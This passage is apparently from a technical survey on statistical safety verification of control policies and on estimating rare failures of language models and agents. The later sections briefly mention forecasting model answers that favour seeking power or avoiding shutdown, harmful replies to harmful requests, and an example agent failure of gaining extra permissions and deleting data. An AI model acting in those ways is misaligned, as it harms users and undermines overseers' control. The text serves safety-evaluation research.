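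Many such tools use a sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the test must decide between a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 1,000, with a 5 percent risk of either mistake. It accepts the lower rate after about 3,270 runs without a failure. Each failure adds about 2,560 runs to that requirement, and the test rejects the lower rate if two failures occur within the first 1,800 runs.

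The method needs a probability for everything that varies. If a pilot can choose between three responses, the modeller has to specify how often pilots choose each one, whereas a worst-case verifier can allow all three. A finite run must also be enough to check the specification, so simulation can't establish that something never happens over unlimited time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each run a score, such as the pendulum's largest lean, and bounds the score of the next run. Unlike a count of failures, the scores show how close the other runs came to failing. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the method's use for control systems.

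The argument only involves ranks. If an engineer simulates 19 runs and then a twentieth under the same conditions, the twentieth has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest lean of all. The largest lean among the first 19 is therefore a bound that the next run respects with a probability of 95 percent. In general, with K earlier runs and a permitted failure chance δ, the bound is the p-th smallest score, where

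p = (K + 1)·(1 − δ), rounded up

p is at most K only if K is at least (1 − δ)/δ. If the bound lies on the safe side of the limit, the next run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

With δ = 10⁻⁹, this takes about a billion runs, a third as many as the zero-failure rule. It takes fewer because the guarantee is weaker, since the probability averages over the earlier runs as well as the next one. A set of 19 runs may by chance contain only small leans, and for 14 percent of 19-run sets the bound covers less than 90 percent of future runs. To be 95 percent confident that the bound covers at least 95 percent of future runs, the engineer needs 59 runs, the same number as the zero-failure rule requires.

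Conformal prediction assumes that the old runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under identical conditions are exchangeable. The method assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the distribution.

### Adding up guarantees for single steps

If the bound at each step holds with 95 percent probability, the probability that all the bounds hold at once is generally lower. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that errors at different steps can be correlated in any way.

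The union bound adds the failure chances of all steps, which allows for the worst case, in which no two failures occur in the same run. For an overall failure chance of α over T steps, each step is allowed only α/T. With α = 5 percent and 20 steps, every step needs 99.75 percent coverage, which takes at least 399 runs instead of the 19 needed for 95 percent. With 10,000 steps, it takes about 200,000 runs.

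The resulting bounds are also wider than necessary. Lindemann and colleagues predicted the paths of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds, using 596 runs for calibration. They aimed for 95 percent coverage of the whole path. The union bound gave 99.4 percent coverage, while a single score for each run gave 94.6 percent with smaller regions.

That single score is the largest prediction error at any step, so the horizon no longer affects how many runs the method needs. But errors usually grow with time, so the last steps would dominate an unscaled score. Lindemann and colleagues divided each step's error by the largest error at that step in 50 separate runs. The calibration runs can't supply these scaling factors, because the scores would then depend on each other.

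Some methods use statistics only for the part of the system that nobody can model. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, bound the errors of a neural network that reads camera or lidar data, then compute reachable sets with the known physics. They divide the state space into regions with separate error bounds, since a camera image may be blurred only at high speed. For a simulated car on a hill and a small racing car, this gave much smaller reachable sets than time-dependent bounds did. But the sets still grow from step to step, so the method depends on the length of the horizon, unlike tests on whole runs.

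### When the policy changes what it meets

When a car drives more boldly, pedestrians behave differently around it, so runs recorded under the old policy are no longer exchangeable with runs under the new one. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this endogenous distribution shift.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that stays outside a tube around a pedestrian's predicted path. The tube's radius is calculated from past prediction errors, with a target coverage of 90 percent. A smaller radius lets the car pass closer, which makes the pedestrian deviate further from the prediction. When the car updated the radius after every 1,000 runs without allowing for this reaction, coverage fell to nearly zero before recovering. Coverage also fell to nearly zero when the radius was fixed from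 old data.

Their correction enlarges the new radius by

β · (largest change in any of the car's actions)

where β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift in response. Coverage then stayed at the target while the radius shrank. The guarantee requires a safe starting radius and a valid β. β depends on the horizon, and it can grow exponentially if the system amplifies small differences.

A system can leave the tube without colliding. In a second test with quadcopters, all the methods avoided collisions in every run, probably because the other quadcopters had learned to keep clear. The proof that the radius converges doesn't cover that test, because it requires a feedback strength below 1/3 and the test used 0.6.

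A simpler remedy is to freeze the policy and collect new runs with it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise states its basic guarantee for a fixed policy. Any later repair to the policy requires a new test, and freezing it doesn't help if other people change their behavior after deployment, for example if drivers learn that an automated car always yields and start cutting in front of it.

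### Mapping unsafe decisions by sampling

Sampling can also estimate where a policy makes bad decisions, a problem that is #P-hard to solve exactly. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, which draws random inputs from a box. If the network's decisions are safe for all of them, ε-ProVe accepts the box as safe. If all are unsafe, it labels the box unsafe. If the results are mixed, it splits the box and repeats the test on each part.

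The zero-failure rule can also bound the fraction of a box's volume that is safe. If n samples from the box are all safe, at least a fraction R of the box is safe with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. For R = 99.5 percent and 99.9 percent confidence, n is about 1,380, whatever the size of the network. If the confidence has to hold for 1,000 boxes at once, the union bound only doubles the number of samples needed for each box, because n depends on the logarithm of the permitted error.

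*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 labelled inputs. It collects the boxes of the input space in which every training example has the desired label, then tests each box with fresh samples. On a lunar lander, skipping this test raised the error from 0.3 to 3.5 percent, because in some boxes the training examples all had the desired label only by chance.

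The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares these programs with exact enumeration and with PREMAP, whose boxes come with a proof. "Coverage" is the share of the true region that the program found, and "error" is the share of its answer that is wrong.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
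| Vertical collision avoidance | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Most of the speed-up on collision avoidance came from accepting 90 percent coverage. PREMAP reached that coverage without any statistical error and was about 500 times as fast as exact enumeration. Sampling was a further 20 to 40 times as fast. The time for exact enumeration may also have been measured on different hardware, since *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) reports very similar times, 6,326 to 6,435 seconds each for eight of these networks, which have only 21 hidden neurons.

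The region in the collision-avoidance test contains the inputs for which the network selects a particular advisory, and those inputs are not necessarily unsafe. The programs could map unsafe inputs the same way, but a map with 90 percent coverage would leave out a tenth of them. All of these results concern single decisions, not whole runs.

### Policies with memory

Many combinations of values in a recurrent policy's hidden state can never occur, so a verifier that includes them may report failures that cannot happen in any run.

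*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, May 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a program that tries to test only hidden states that the policy can reach. It records the hidden states that the policy reaches during training and fits a classifier to recognise them. It then draws random hidden states, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and measures how often the policy picks a forbidden action.

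The error bound uses Hoeffding's inequality. A measured share is within ε of the true share with confidence 1 − δ if the number of samples N satisfies

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The total margin is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that rate and the sampling error of the final estimate. In one example, the measured error rate is 1 percent and the other two terms are 2 percent each, for a total of 5 percent. Achieving this margin with 99.9 percent overall confidence takes about 10,400 samples to test the classifier and the same number to test the policy.

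The experiments used ten trained policies per task. In the navigation tasks, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles and sees only the adjacent cells. In the other tasks, two agents have to push a box together. The baseline bounds the network's outputs and uses the same classifier. The margins hold with 99 percent confidence.

| Task | Hidden units | Baseline | Random hidden states, unfiltered | RNN-ProVe | RNN-ProVe time |
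|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.4% in 216 s | 23.9% | 1.4% ± 1.0 | 0.027 s |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.0% in 1,051 s | 21.2% | 13.4% ± 1.1 | 0.021 s |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | No result in 45 min | 4.9% | 0.8% ± 2.6 | 0.022 s |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | – | – | 1.2% ± 1.8 | 0.018 s |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | – | – | 1.7% ± 2.1 | 0.048 s |

The agreement with the baseline on the two smaller grids is good evidence that the sampling works, though both methods used the same classifier. On the smallest grid, an exact list of reachable hidden states gave almost the same answer, 1.44 percent. The times evidently exclude the classifier's training.

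On the largest grid, the result is consistent with any violation rate from zero to 3.4 percent, which is a weak guarantee for a safety-critical system. Even that range may be too narrow, because the classifier that accepted 13 percent of the random hidden states had an error rate of 1.6 percent. If it wrongly accepted 1.6 percent of all the random states, about an eighth of the states it kept would be errors.

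The percentages also describe shares of the accepted hidden states at a given position. They don't measure how often a real run ends in a collision, because the policy may reach some of those states very often and others almost never.

### Rare failures and impossible histories

All these guarantees can miss rare failures. Three million clean runs show only that the failure probability μ is below one in a million. A fleet of cars that makes ten million trips a day could pass that test and still crash about ten times a day.

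Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations require huge samples and attribute this to the difficulty of the counting problem. Much of the sample size, however, comes from their choice of inequality. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's formula requires 1.8 × 10¹⁸ samples, while the zero-failure rule needs 3 × 10⁹ to show that a rate is below 10⁻⁹. Neither a better inequality nor more samples can bring the total margin below the classifier's own error. Splitting and importance sampling can reach rarer failures with fewer runs, but they risk missing a whole failure region without anyone noticing.

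Marzari and Marchesini reply that worst-case analysis is poorly suited to policies with memory because it counts histories that never occur. The unfiltered samples support part of this claim. On the smallest grid, they gave a violation rate 17 times the true rate, and loose bounds on the hidden state can include the same impossible values.

An exact analysis that starts from the initial state doesn't have this problem. The mixed-integer method that Hosseini and colleagues applied to a lunar lander tracks the controller's memory from the first step, so it includes only histories that are possible under its model. However, it takes a long time to solve.

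Exact analysis includes histories that are possible but extremely unlikely, such as the pendulum being pushed at full strength twenty times in a row. If the pushes come from the wind, an engineer can ignore that sequence. But an attacker who controls the pushes can choose it every time, and random testing would almost certainly have missed it.

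## Rare failures of language models and agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program draws one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. The state is therefore the text so far, the policy is the model, and a trajectory is a complete output. An agent is a language model that can use tools. This adds a second loop, in which the model writes a command, such as a search or a file deletion, and reads the result before writing the next command.

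A language model is easier to analyse than the pendulum in one respect. The engineer has to assume a distribution for the pendulum's pushes, but a language model computes the probabilities of its own random choices. Anyone who can read those probabilities can calculate the exact chance of any given output to a fixed prompt. The engineer still has to assume or sample what users will type and how an agent's tools will respond.

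### What blocks exact verification

Size is the most obvious obstacle to verifying language models. The largest network in the 2026 verification contest was only about as big as GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and the winning tool struggled with far smaller transformers.

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, are also not piecewise linear. Their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, which gives a score s for each earlier token. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

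weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Big-M constraints cannot represent these curves exactly, so in every attention layer a verifier has to enclose them between bounds, as it does with the pendulum's sine term. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues list transformers as supported only for single decisions, with results that are sound but incomplete.

Transformers are also harder to verify because their input grows with every token, whereas a recurrent controller's memory has a fixed size. Each copy of the network in an unrolled program would therefore be larger than the last. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token outputs.

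Finally, nobody has a formula for "unsafe text". *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests using a second model to define the failure. For example, code could count as buggy if GPT-4 answers "yes" when asked whether it contains bugs. That definition is precise, but an exact verifier would have to encode GPT-4 as well, and GPT-4's mistakes would carry over into the result. For an agent, the verifier would also need a formal model of the file systems, websites and people the agent interacts with. Researchers therefore estimate how often failures happen instead.

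### Rare single tokens

Wu and Hilton studied a small version of the problem, using models with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness was in the input. Each input token was drawn independently, for example from the tokens found in Python code. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token next. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, which is too few for plain sampling to find most of these events.

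Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that raise the target token's score. The first adjusts each input position separately. The second changes one token at a time in a Markov chain, so it can account for interactions between tokens. The first did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones.

A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs, without searching for special ones. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, recombines the parts in every possible pairing as if they were independent, and counts the pairings that would produce the target token. With 65,000 inputs, this gives about four billion pairings. The method was less accurate than importance sampling.

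Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods of this kind because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a failing input. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

The reference probabilities came from 4.3 billion random inputs per setting. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur about four times in that sample, so its reference probability has a standard error of roughly 50 percent. Many of the methods' estimates were also zero, and the error measure does not work for zeros. Wu and Hilton therefore fitted a correction to each method's estimates using the reference probabilities, which would not be available in a real application.

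Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace that correction with an error measure that stays finite at zero. They also apply multilevel splitting to the model's activations. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one.

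The ranking can reverse under Wu and Hilton's measure, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This favours Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which tends to overestimate. Splitting is also biased, because it samples from a fitted distribution of activations instead of the real one. Both studies cover only single tokens from small models.

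### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A model that passes a test of a thousand queries may still fail when it answers a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such failures from the riskiest queries in a small test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 10⁻⁶ will almost certainly produce no failure in the test, but it is a million times more likely to produce one than a query with a probability of 10⁻¹².

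The forecast assumes that the riskiest queries follow a regular pattern. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

−ln(−ln p(n)) rises in a straight line with ln n

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts this line if the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of three possible types. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a quarter, and should shrink by another quarter with each further factor of ten. One query in 100,000 should then exceed about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400.

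The forecasting method was tested on Claude models from 2024, mostly by predicting the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When it used 900 queries to predict the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, which went down to 100 queries, 72 percent were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some misses were very large. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

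Jones and colleagues also forecast "actions" such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but these were answers to multiple-choice questions. The queries were 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before users interact with it. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 where no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not.

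The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contains, but adversaries who adapt to the model will send different ones. The forecasts would also miss failures with a separate, very rare cause. If one query in a million contains a phrase that reliably triggers the behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries will probably not include it, and its ten riskiest queries will provide no evidence of it.

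### Sampling whole answers

A model can compute the probability of a fixed sentence in one pass. But real failures can take many forms, and measuring their total probability requires sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this with importance sampling. It samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and another model judges each answer.

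In a test of five open models on 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, some of its estimates were as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and 10,000 plain samples are too few to check probabilities far below 10⁻⁴.

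Rewording a request without changing its meaning could matter more than any sampling error. For the model Phi-4, one rewording raised the estimated probability of failure from about one in a million to 19 percent. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave once many people use it.

In one of their adjustments, which matters for long outputs, the altered model writes only the first part of an answer and the original model writes the rest. The importance weight then has factors only for the first part.

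### Iterative Unalignment

Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour to build their proposal, which is difficult if the behaviour almost never occurs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by Hanming Yang, Daksh Mittal and colleagues, avoids this by training the proposal with a substitute score. The estimator is the usual weighted failure count, with one likelihood ratio per token. The proposal is a copy of the model with slightly changed weights. If the event is that a certain token appears anywhere in the output, training maximises

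(average log-probability of that token over all steps) − λ · (divergence from the original model, summed over all steps)

The first term gives a useful signal even when the token has never appeared. The second keeps the proposal close to the original. The program raises λ when the importance weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary.

Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could check. They added up the probability that the original model assigned to a token at each step until it first appeared, rather than counting how often it appeared, so every ordinary output contributed to the reference value. About a million outputs gave a standard error of 0.74 percent for a token with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, although a token that rare would almost certainly not have appeared in any of them.

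The table shows how many samples each method needs for 95 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference. The last column includes training time. The single-token rows average ten events each.

| Model and event | Output length | Probability | Plain samples | Proposal samples | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, one token | 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
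| GPT-2 Small, one token | 30 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 77 million | 255 | 1,660 |
| GPT-2 Small, one token | 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Gemma-2, one token | 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 135 million | 1,445 | – |
| GPT-2 Small, three tokens in a set order | 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| GPT-2 Small, three tokens in any order | 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
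| GPT-2 Small, three common words in a set order | 10 tokens | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |

For the 50-token events, this cuts the time from 25 days to about 37 minutes on a graphics processor. With only 128 samples after training, the typical 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ was 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15. That is precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check a probability closely against a limit. For common events, training takes far longer than plain sampling.

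Other samplers did much worse. Versions of the cross-entropy method gave no measurable gain on the 50-token events. A Markov chain method by Jake Dorman and colleagues had a somewhat larger computing budget but never produced any of the three test events with probabilities below 10⁻⁵.

### Failing outputs that the proposal neglects

Yang and colleagues use "under-coverage" for the case where a proposal gives some failing outputs too little probability compared with the original model. If r is the share of proposal outputs in which the event occurs, the squared relative error of a single sample is

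(1 − r)/r + χ²/r

χ² is zero if the proposal produces the different kinds of failing output in the same proportions as the original does, and it grows as the proportions diverge. Training can easily raise r while making χ² worse, by concentrating on a few easy ways to produce the token. With a small fixed λ, the proposal collapsed in this way and its estimates were far too low.

When a proposal misses some failures, the sampled weights may not reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise a different divergence, which is easier to measure because it depends mainly on outputs that the proposal does produce. They acknowledge that this penalty does not guarantee coverage and cannot recover failing outputs that the substitute score misses.

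A score for a realistic failure is harder to write than one for a single token. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, one suggested approach is to reward the delete command alone, since the failure cannot happen without it. In a preliminary test, a proposal trained for one token was used on events that required further tokens or accepted alternatives to that token. It remained useful, but its error grew as the events differed more from the one it was trained for.

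### From short outputs to long agent runs

None of these methods has estimated a rare failure over a long agent run.

| Source | What varies | Event | Length tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Input | One chosen token | One token |
| Parulekar and Liu | Input | One chosen token | One token |
| Jones and colleagues | Input and output | Set sentence, keyword or multiple-choice answer | One answer |
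| Angell and colleagues | Output | Any answer judged harmful | One whole answer |
| *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* | Output | Chosen tokens or a profanity score | 10 to 50 tokens |

Fifty tokens is about two sentences, and an agent may write many thousands of tokens. If the tokens' factors were independent and each had a second moment of 1.05, the weight would have a second moment of about 11 over 50 tokens and 10¹⁰⁶ over 5,000. Replies from tools and users add no factors because their probabilities cancel. Angell and colleagues give such an estimator for conversations with a simulated user, but leave testing it to future work.

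Several 2026 studies of long-running agents measure where ordinary task failures begin, rather than rare ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that small error rates per step compound until agents that are reliable on short tasks fail almost every long one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 2,518 runs on programming, command-line and science tasks, with averages of 10 to 33 steps and a maximum of 200. That is enough to study common errors, but even if 2,518 independent runs of one agent contained no catastrophe, they would only show with 95 percent confidence that its catastrophe rate is below about 1 in 840 runs.

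*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the median fault entered a failed run 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. If rare catastrophes also begin early, an importance-sampling proposal could change only the opening steps and leave the rest to the original model, so there would be fewer likelihood ratios to multiply. But half of the faults in these runs entered after the 18 percent mark, and a proposal that changed only the steps before it would produce those later faults no more often than plain simulation does.
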